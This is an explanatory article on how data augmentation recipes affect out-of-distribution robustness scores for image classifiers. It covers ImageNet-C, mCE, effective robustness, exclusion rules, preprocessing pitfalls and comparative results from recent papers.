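# How data augmentation choices affect out-of-distribution robustness results

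## What are out-of-distribution robustness and data augmentation?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its data (a photograph flipped left to right, a sentence paraphrased) along with the originals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a model performs on inputs that differ from those it was trained on. Augmentation can raise a model's score on such inputs, and the size of the gain depends on how closely the alterations resemble the test inputs. Most of the controlled evidence comes from image classification, where a model names the object in a picture, so the examples below are pictures.

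The idea is older than deep learning. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, trace it back at least to 1992, when a researcher named Baird built a generator that took an image and computed a degraded version of it. (Bayesian statisticians use the same term for an unrelated technique, the introduction of auxiliary variables to ease a computation.)

### Distributions and shifts

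An image classifier's training set might include a sharp daylight photograph of a dog, labelled "dog". The training set is a sample from a much larger body of pictures that someone could have collected in the same way, and the training distribution is the probability distribution over that larger body. In this example, sharp daylight photographs of dogs have a fair share of the probability, and charcoal drawings of dogs have almost none. The test distribution is the corresponding distribution for the pictures used to evaluate the model. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift, and a test that involves one is out of distribution.

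A picture of the dog can undergo several kinds of shift. One is blur, like that caused by a moving camera. If a program adds the blur afterwards, the change is a corruption, which is a synthetic change to a test image that leaves its label the same. The best-known collection of corruptions is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most types imitate a physical or digital cause. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when a camera moves quickly, and frost when ice crystals coat a lens.

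A line sketch of the dog keeps its outline but loses the fur, the colours and the pavement. ImageNet's collectors told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so the dataset gives a model few such pictures to train on. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues gathered 30,000 of them (cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys) for 200 of the ImageNet classes.

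The dog may instead sit outside a pharmacy in Lyon. The photograph is as sharp as the one from Toronto and has not been digitally altered, but the architecture and shop sign are different. The same researchers tested a classifier of shop fronts on this kind of change. Its training images came from the United States, Mexico and Canada, and one of its test sets came from France, with the year and type of camera held fixed.

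A short program can blur the dog photo, but no such program can turn images from Toronto into images from Lyon, and making a convincing sketch takes an artist or another neural network. Corruptions are therefore easy to generate for both testing and training, and most problems with robustness scores arise from this dual use.

In all these cases the right answer is still "dog", and a robust model gives it. OOD detection is a separate task, in which the model should flag inputs that belong to none of its classes. Corruption robustness also differs from adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over a set of corruptions. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker could tailor to one model.

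### What augmentation does to a picture and its label

The simplest augmentations are geometric. A training program mirrors an image, crops it, rotates it a few degrees, shears it or shifts it sideways, and keeps the label. This assumes that the change doesn't matter to the task, which is not always true. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) notes that rotating a handwritten 6 far enough turns it into a 9, and that a large enough shift can push the object out of the frame.

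Colour augmentations change an image's brightness, contrast or saturation. Some are harsher, such as solarize, which inverts all pixel values above a threshold. Noise augmentations alter individual pixels. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and speckle noise multiplies each by a random factor close to one. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise only within a square region, and the related Cutout blanks out the square. None of these changes the label, so a picture of a dog is still labelled "dog" even if the blank square covers the dog.

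Mixing methods change the label too. Mixup, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, lays two training pictures over each other like a double exposure and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two pictures, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels written as vectors, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, both the picture and the label are half dog and half cat. A setting called $\alpha$ controls how even the blends tend to be. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found gains for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, where most blends are one picture with a faint trace of the other. Large values left the model underfitted. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label by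 area. For example, a dog picture with a cat patch over 40% of the frame is labeled "dog 0.6, cat 0.4".

In practice people combine such operations into an augmentation recipe, the full set of alterations that a training run uses, with their strengths, probabilities and order. The literature often calls this a policy; *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes a policy as a composition of image operations, each with a probability of application and a magnitude. A recipe can come from an automated search, as in *AutoAugment* (2018). The first line of its recipe for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, shears the image horizontally with probability 0.9 at magnitude 4, then inverts the colours with probability 0.2 at magnitude 3. Another line includes a vertical shift with probability 0.0, so that operation is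 listed but never applied. A list of operations without their probabilities and magnitudes therefore gives rather little information about how the training images were altered.

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) combines operations at random instead of using search. Because long chains of operations soon make a picture unrecognisable, the method by default makes three altered versions of the dog, each through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, and averages them with random weights. It then blends that average with the original, again in a random proportion. The result looks like several slightly displaced and recoloured dogs laid over one another, and is still labelled "dog". AugMix also adds a term to the loss (the number that training tries to make small) that penalises the model for giving different answers to the original and to two blended versions of it.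 That term is part of the training recipe, which includes the augmentation recipe, loss, schedule, regularisation and optimiser.

Two families use a neural network to make the pictures. The first, style transfer, repaints the dog in the style of an artwork, keeping its shape and label but not its texture. The second is generated data. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced with their test sets, passes the photograph through an image-to-image network, such as one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures, while randomly damaging that network's weights and internal signals. The output is a distorted but recognisable dog that keeps the original label. Other generators make a new picture from a class name, which becomes its label.

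### How a recipe changes the training distribution

Without augmentation, training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

With augmentation, each example's loss becomes an expectation over the alterations that the recipe might have applied to it:

$$\bar{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, g x_i, y_i)\big]$$

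The symbol $g$ stands for one complete alteration, such as "mirror, then rotate by seven degrees", and $Q$ is the probability distribution over alterations that the recipe defines. Training programs estimate the expectation rather than compute it exactly. As Chen and colleagues describe the procedure, the program picks a small batch of examples at each step, draws a new $g$ for each, and adjusts the parameters according to the loss on the altered batch. Each adjustment is a noisy estimate of the one that the full expectation would give, and the noise averages out over many steps. If training makes 100 passes over the data, the model is trained on up to 100 versions of the Toronto dog.

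Mixup and CutMix combine two training examples and change the label, so they do not fit this formula. Zhang and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each training example represents a neighbourhood of possible examples, and training samples an image and its label together from that neighbourhood. Mirroring, added noise and Mixup then differ only in how they define the neighbourhood.

Data augmentation replaces the original training distribution with a new one, in which each example is produced by drawing an original example and an alteration, then applying the alteration. Bouyahia and colleagues show that the two distributions are the same when the alterations leave the original distribution unchanged. Rotating microscope images of tissue comes close to this case, because a slide has no natural top and all orientations are equally common. Street photographs of dogs do have a natural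 top, so rotating them shifts probability toward images that rarely appeared in the original collection.

Augmentation can make a model less accurate on ordinary data. Bouyahia and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between a model's error on unaltered data and its error on the augmented training set. One of the three terms in that limit grows with the divergence between the original and augmented distributions. This does not prove that strong augmentation hurts, but it is consistent with the common experience that mild alterations help and aggressive ones can hurt.

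Whether a robustness test is out of distribution depends on the training run as well as the test, so it can't be determined from the benchmark's name alone. Suppose two models have the same architecture and train on the same photographs. The first trains with only mirroring and cropping. The second also trains with blur, applied at random one time in ten, so 100 passes through the data include about ten blurred versions of each photograph. The same test of blurred pictures is then out of distribution for the first model but largely in distribution for the second.

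### Exposure and the exclusion rule

Exposure is the degree to which training data already contain something resembling the test shift. It undermines the usual interpretation of a robustness score, because anyone who knows which corruptions a test contains can train a model on them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, call this a trivial adaptation to the test distribution. A high score would then reflect training on the test's corruptions, such as blur, and would not show how the model handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

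In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues show that an image network can do well on the distortion it trained on but fail on one that looks much the same to people. They trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on pictures in 16 everyday classes (dog, car, chair and so on), each version with a different distortion in its training data. They also showed distorted pictures to people in a laboratory for a fifth of a second each. Each network consistently beat the people on the exact distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance level (about 6% with 16 classes) on the similar-looking uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel.

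Taken alone, the result on the noise used in training would suggest that these networks handle noise better than people do. A firm whose cameras produce blurry images should train its model on blur, but the model's score on blurry images is then not evidence of how it will handle shifts it wasn't trained on.

The usual remedy is to keep a test's corruptions out of the training augmentations when reporting results on that test. Hendrycks and Dietterich set out the original version of this rule with ImageNet-C. They discourage training on its corruptions, since this would lead researchers to overestimate robustness, and ask those who do it anyway to say so clearly. They still allow cropping, mirroring and distortions from outside the test, such as uniform noise. They also supply four more corruptions only for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

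Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues applied the rule strictly in AugMix. They used AutoAugment's operations without contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, and used no noise or blur. They also applied the rule to the competing methods, running AutoAugment without the overlapping operations and replacing the Gaussian noise in Patch Gaussian with uniform noise.

Only two of the five operations that the researchers removed, contrast and brightness, share a name with an ImageNet-C corruption. They removed the other three because they thought these overlapped with the test, and another team could judge differently. An augmentation can also resemble a test corruption without sharing its name. Mintun and colleagues point out that when AugMix overlays several shifted copies of a picture, the result can look much like motion blur.

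## How is out-of-distribution performance measured?

The simplest measure of OOD performance is the share of shifted test pictures that a model labels wrongly. Most published scores start from that error rate and then adjust it, for example for the difficulty of the pictures or for the model's accuracy on ordinary ones. These adjustments can change which of two models comes out ahead, and an augmentation recipe can move some of the adjusted scores without making a model any more robust. (OOD detection has its own scores.)

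### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, ranging from barely noticeable to almost destroying the picture, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation images.

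Real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength, so the programs add some randomness where possible, such as a different fog cloud for each foggy picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich then saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture from the Gaussian noise set also has a little compression damage.

### Average error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The average corruption error is the plain mean over severities and types:

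$$\text{avg}(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}$$

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so the same error rate means different things on the two. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early and comparatively weak image network. The result is the corruption error (CE), and its mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error (mCE):

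$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad mCE^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}CE^f_c$$

Researchers usually write CE and mCE as percentages, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100. Lower scores are better. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, with a CE of 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted glass blur.

Average error and mCE can rank models differently. The invented example below has only two corruption types and one severity.

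| Model | Error on clean images | Error on noisy images | Error on blurred images | Average corruption error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 60% | 55.0 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| B | 24% | 60.5% | 50% | 55.25 | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| AlexNet | 40% | 90% | 80% | 85.0 | 100 | 100 |

Model A has the lower average error, by a quarter of a point, but B has the lower mCE. A's two ratios are 50/90 and 60/80, with a mean of 65.3%, and B's are 60.5/90 and 50/80, with a mean of 64.9%. B benefits because it does better than A on blur, where AlexNet's error is lower and each point of error therefore raises the ratio by more (1/80 against 1/90 for noise). If AlexNet's two error rates were swapped, A would have the lower mCE too.

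Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE equals the average error. Any baseline does serve the purpose of the correction, but the choice can still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, avoids this problem by reporting both the mCE and the average error.

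Neither measure shows where a gain comes from, either. Noise makes up three of the 15 corruption types, or a fifth of the score. A recipe that cuts the error by 25 points on each kind of noise, and only on noise, lowers the average error by 5 points, the same as a recipe that cuts it by 5 points on all 15 types. Readers need the 15 separate values to tell whether an improvement extends beyond the corruptions that resemble the augmentation.

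Relative mCE addresses a different question, which is how much a model loses when the pictures get worse. It subtracts the error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The mean over the 15 corruption types is the relative mCE. In the invented example, A does far better on this measure because its clean error is higher, which leaves less room for its error to rise. The real ResNet-50 makes many fewer mistakes than AlexNet on both clean images (23.9% against 43.5%) and corrupted ones, yet its relative mCE is 105.0, so corruption raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images mostly reflected better general accuracy.

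Relative mCE can improve just because augmentation makes a model worse on clean images. Suppose a harsh recipe raises model A's clean error from 30% to 35% and doesn't change its errors on noise and blur. Its relative mCE then improves from 57.5 to about 46. A relative mCE is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is another way to separate robustness from general accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and used it to argue that most robustness methods of the time helped little on unaltered photographs from new sources. In the paper's example, model C (as it is called here) gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model D gets 90% and 76%. D is more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points to the shift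 and C loses only 5.

A raw difference is still a poor guide, since the normal size of the drop depends on how accurate a model is. Taori and colleagues therefore plot many reference models, with standard accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a curve $\beta$ through them. For any standard accuracy, the curve gives the shifted accuracy of a typical model. Effective robustness is a model's height above the curve:

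$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, which stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%:

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here expit is the inverse of logit, and $w$ and $b$ come from an ordinary regression on the reference models. With the invented values $w = 1$ and $b = -0.6$, model C has logit(0.80) − 0.6 = 1.386 − 0.6 = 0.786, so its predicted accuracy is expit(0.786) = 68.7%. Its actual accuracy is 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.3 points. Model D's predicted accuracy is 83.2%, and its effective robustness is −7.2 points.

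Effective robustness shares the weakness of relative mCE. If a harsh recipe lowered C's standard accuracy to 78% and left its shifted accuracy at 75%, its predicted shifted accuracy would fall to 66.1% and its effective robustness would rise to +8.9 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the intervention, which is zero in this example. They want a useful method to score above zero on both measures, but real methods often don't. ResNet-50 models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of +4.3 points on a test made of neighbouring video frames, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

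The approach also requires the reference models' accuracies to lie close to a curve. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they had to fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. The relation between standard and shifted accuracy also breaks down for some corruptions, so a single effective robustness figure for ImageNet-C deserves more caution than one for a test set of new photographs.

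### Which models set the curve?

Effective robustness is measured relative to reference models, so their augmentation recipes influence the result. Taori and colleagues fitted their curve to 78 "standard" models, meaning ImageNet models trained without a specific focus on robustness. Standard models are hard to separate from robustness interventions. Taori and colleagues counted EfficientNets (a family of image networks in increasing sizes) trained with AutoAugment as standard, along with some trained with RandAugment, a similar recipe. They counted ResNets trained with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout or AugMix as robustness interventions, although both groups use augmentation well beyond cropping and mirroring.

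AutoAugment was designed to improve ordinary accuracy, so it is reasonable to call these models standard. But its use is also associated with better scores on corrupted images. The table below gives accuracies from Taori and colleagues for EfficientNet B1 to B5. "Corrupted" is their average over 38 corruption conditions.

| EfficientNet size | Standard accuracy, without AutoAugment | Standard accuracy, with AutoAugment | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
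|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 77.91 | 78.72 | 47.07 | 51.19 |
| B2 | 78.89 | 79.78 | 50.05 | 53.50 |
| B3 | 80.21 | 81.05 | 53.31 | 55.50 |
| B4 | 82.23 | 82.55 | 57.20 | 59.59 |
| B5 | 83.11 | 83.63 | 60.28 | 62.30 |

The same model can score above or below expectation depending on whether the baseline models use AutoAugment. DPN-98, another standard model on the list, has a standard accuracy of 79.22% and gets 51.82% on the corrupted images. As a rough estimate, a straight line between EfficientNet B2 and B3 without AutoAugment gives an expected 50.9% on the corrupted images at that standard accuracy, so DPN-98 is about one point above expectation. With AutoAugment, the line between B1 and B2 gives 52.3%, so DPN-98 is about half a point below.

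A few augmented models shift the curve only slightly in the full set of 78 models, which is a much larger reference group than five. On ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected later by ImageNet's original procedure, the versions with and without AutoAugment differ in effective robustness by less than one point at every size from B1 to B5. The shift is larger if most of the reference models use strong augmentation, which could easily happen as such recipes become the default. A new recipe would then look weaker than it would against an older group. An effective robustness of +2 points is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the reference models and their recipes.

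A second difficulty arises when models are trained on different datasets. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with class names. The YFCC models appeared more robust with ImageNet as the standard test and ImageNetV2 as the shifted one. When the researchers instead built the standard test from YFCC pictures, labelled by matching captions to class names, the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

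The reversal happens because a model does somewhat worse on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. The curve then predicts a lower accuracy for it on the shifted test, and its actual accuracy there is more likely to exceed that prediction.

Shi and colleagues' solution is to use one standard test for each training dataset and predict shifted accuracy from both:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

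Here $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests. A plane replaces the curve, and effective robustness is how far the model's out-of-distribution accuracy lies above that plane. The plane was fit to models trained on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two, often with only part of the data so that accuracies would vary widely.

Most of the apparent differences disappeared. For 14 models trained on LAION, a large set of captioned web images, average effective robustness over four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to about zero. The plane also predicted much better than the curve. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues' set of cartoons, tattoos and other renditions, the typical prediction error for the ImageNet and LAION models fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

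Some of that agreement comes from the method, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models whose heights they then measured, and a fitted plane runs through the middle of its own data. Their test on other models is therefore more informative. They downloaded OpenCLIP models trained on LAION and left them out of the fit. The average for these models fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though they kept 7.49 points on ImageNet-R alone. Training data explain most of the apparent advantage but perhaps not all of it.

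The method can only be used when each model's training data is known, which rules out models with private training data. It also assumes that training did not change the data much "beyond basic data augmentation". Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about SLIP, a CLIP variant that also learns from altered copies of its images, because they couldn't say what its training distribution was. The same doubt applies to any strong augmentation recipe, because the ordinary ImageNet test no longer exactly matches the altered training distribution. For models that all use one dataset, Shi and colleagues suggest also looking at the original measure, since the two can rank models differently.

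### Left-out domains, groups and classes

All the measures so far average over a whole test set, so they can stay steady even when performance on part of it drops sharply. Scoring parts of the test set separately can reveal these drops, and researchers divide test sets in several ways.

One way to measure out-of-distribution performance is to hold back an entire kind of data from training and test on it. A researcher with photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects trains a model on the photographs and cartoons and tests it on the sketches, then repeats this with each of the other kinds held back. Each kind is called a domain, and the research area is called domain generalisation. Testing on a random tenth of the pooled data would not measure how the model handles a new kind of picture, because the model would have trained on all three kinds.

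In a comparison of this type cited by Taori and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested eight algorithms designed for new domains and found that ordinary training did as well or better. Even when a domain is held out, augmentation can expose the model to similar images. Removing colour or repainting textures, for example, makes training images look more like sketches, even if the training set contains none. The score on sketches then partly measures that resemblance, just as a blur score does for a model trained on shifted and overlaid copies of images.

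Worst-group accuracy is useful when the groups are already present in training but in unequal numbers. The evaluator divides the test pictures into groups, computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g(f)$$

In a hypothetical test with 900 pictures of dogs on pavement and 100 of dogs on snow, a model gets 95% of the pavement pictures and 40% of the snow pictures right, for an average of 89.5%. A new augmentation recipe changes these to 97% and 35%. The average rises to 90.8%, but the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on snow, falls by 5 points. Someone who reads only the average would adopt the recipe, even though it makes the model worse for users in snowy places.

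Some training methods are designed to improve this number directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, for example, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. But someone must define and label the groups beforehand, and the measure cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought to make a group for. It is also noisy. With 100 pictures and a true accuracy near 40%, chance typically moves the measured figure by about 5 points either way, so the drop in this example could be due to chance.

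Per-class accuracy groups test examples by their labels, which every classification test already has. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images for each of its 1,000 classes, so one class can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If accuracy on one dog breed fell from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy would drop by 0.05 points, which is easy to miss.

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering it for a few classes, because an alteration that is harmless for most classes may remove what distinguishes those few. For example, training with large rotations could raise average accuracy on tilted handwritten digits but leave the model unable to tell 6 from 9. Reporting accuracy by class would show the problem, especially alongside counts of how often the model mistakes each class for another.

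Performance can also be broken down by individual object. In the video tests that Taori and colleagues used, a model gets credit for a frame only if it also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Average accuracy over all the frames would not show whether a model wavers between "dog" and "cat" as the camera moves. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this more directly with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. They count how often the model's answer changes between frames, whether or not the answer is right. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer 15.6% of the time when only the picture's scale changed.

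### Measurement errors that look like robustness

A model's score can change with how the test images are decoded, resized, cropped, and converted to numbers. Two programs can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels, and the method of shrinking an image matters too. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, note that researchers often copy competitors' results from earlier papers, and they found that some of those results came from inconsistent test preprocessing. To avoid this, they ran all 48 of their ResNet-50 models themselves, on one machine with one set of test transformations.

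Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also cover different corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper's ImageNet-C score covers 19 corruption types, while the standard mCE covers 15. The extra four are usually the types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, so a recipe tuned on one of them, such as speckle noise, as the rules allow, would also be scored on it. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that papers have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines, and it names the source of its AlexNet error rates. Naming the source is a practice worth copying, since a different set of AlexNet error rates changes every mCE.

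Compression causes a subtler error, because it can change which of two models scores higher. A researcher can download the ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed, or corrupt clean images in memory and pass them straight to the model. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the two procedures for a network trained with Gaussian noise and one trained on clean images. On mild fog and mild contrast changes, the noise-trained network did worse than the other when the images were corrupted in memory, but better on the compressed files.

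This is probably because compression leaves small pixel-level errors that training on noise helps a model ignore. The files labelled "fog" test fog and compression together, and at mild severities the compression can determine the result. Someone who used only the files would conclude that noise augmentation helps with fog.

Taori and colleagues kept the two versions separate for this reason, and their results differ. They calculated the correlation between effective robustness to each corruption and effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in varied scenes. For Gaussian blur, the correlation was 0.40 with the downloaded files and −0.07 with corruptions made in memory. Compression may not account for the whole gap, because the researchers wrote their own fast versions of the corruptions for the in-memory test, which may differ from the originals in other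 ways.

Natural test sets can have the same problem, because new photographs may be compressed differently from the old ones. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues therefore used a copy with JPEG settings similar to the original validation images, so that a drop in accuracy would reflect the new pictures rather than their compression.

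## How much do image robustness scores change when the augmentation changes?

A new augmentation recipe can lower a ResNet-50's error on corrupted images by about nine percentage points when most other training settings stay the same. The reduction reaches 17 points in a looser comparison that includes models from other laboratories. On a second test with less familiar corruptions, the same recipes reduce error by less and rank in a different order.

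These figures come from Mintun and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet in 2021. Their baseline used default augmentation, essentially cropping and mirroring. They then added one recipe at a time: AutoAugment, Patch Gaussian, AugMix, or Stylized-ImageNet, which is a copy of the training set repainted by style transfer. They trained five networks with each recipe and averaged the results. (The Stylized-ImageNet networks started from a pre-trained model, a small departure from the common settings.)

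The table also includes three downloaded models, marked with asterisks, that other teams had trained with different settings. One used DeepAugment, and another used DeepAugment with AugMix. The third used adversarial noise training, in which a small second network learns to produce the noise that causes the most classification errors. The scores of these three models reflect their other training settings as well as their augmentation.

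| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise* | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
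| DeepAugment* | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix* | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

### A second test with different corruptions

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test whether the gains extend to corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They started with 30 new corruptions adapted from image filters and noise patterns available online. The corruptions included warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that hide part of the picture. Each had ten levels of severity, and people could still recognise the picture at all of them.

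Mintun and colleagues then looked for the corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C. They measured how each corruption changes the internal features of a trained network, averaged over many images, and treated two corruptions as similar if they change the features in similar ways. Taking the most distant corruptions would have favoured the most destructive ones, so they sampled 100,000 candidate tests, each with ten corruptions at severities that kept the baseline's average error within one point of its error on ImageNet-C. They scored each candidate by the average distance from its corruptions to the nearest one in ImageNet-C, and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to that distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results for any other recipe, so they did not pick corruptions on which a particular recipe does badly.

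Augmentations rank differently on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian is 5.7 points better than AutoAugment on ImageNet-C but 0.9 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar. The same reversal appears on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, where Patch Gaussian's error is 2.4 points lower than AutoAugment's on the old corruptions but 2.8 points higher on a new set that the researchers chose in the same way.

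A few corruptions account for much of the remaining gain. Patch Gaussian cuts the error on "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the picture, from 68.6% to 60.3%. This accounts for about three quarters of its 1.1-point average gain. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is similar in concept to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. They suggest that their distance measure may not have captured the similarity because impulse noise adds bright pixels instead of dark ones. AutoAugment also gains most on this corruption. It does well on a checkerboard pattern that hides parts of the picture, perhaps because its geometric operations also leave empty areas.

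Without those two corruptions, AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's is 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline. AugMix still leads the baseline by about three points, at 54.3%. DeepAugment with AugMix has an error of 49.8%, so its gain is spread more widely across the corruptions. The gain is still uneven, as it lowers error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by at most 2.4 on either of the two corruptions that add sparkles.

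Another possible explanation is that ImageNet-C-bar is harder than ImageNet-C for any model that beats the baseline, since the researchers matched the difficulty of the two tests only for the baseline. They checked this with five strong models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. Three had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. One had the same error on both, and one, trained on a much larger set of images, did 1.1 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar. Every model in the table except the baseline also did worse on ImageNet-C-bar, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The evidence is indirect because the five models differ from those in the table in architecture or training data, but it counts against this explanation.

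### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of augmentation recipes on both kinds of corruption. They used small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each dataset has its own version of the two tests, marked C and C-bar. The table shows some of their results for a WideResNet, a convolutional network like ResNet-50 but with wider layers. Unlike the previous table, it gives accuracies, so higher is better.

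| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, C | CIFAR-100, C-bar | TinyImageNet, C | TinyImageNet, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 48.11 | 46.66 | 24.67 | 31.03 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.04 | 58.10 | 30.32 | 38.17 |
| Random Erasing and noise | 62.42 | 55.94 | 27.54 | 33.26 |
| AugMix | 62.97 | 58.31 | 36.13 | 33.98 |
| TrivialAugment | 64.99 | 58.64 | 39.64 | 37.41 |
| Generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 71.14 | 61.61 | 49.26 | 44.72 |

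Random Erasing blanks out part of the picture, and TrivialAugment picks operations at random from a list much like AutoAugment's. The added noise includes none of the noise types used in the tests. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

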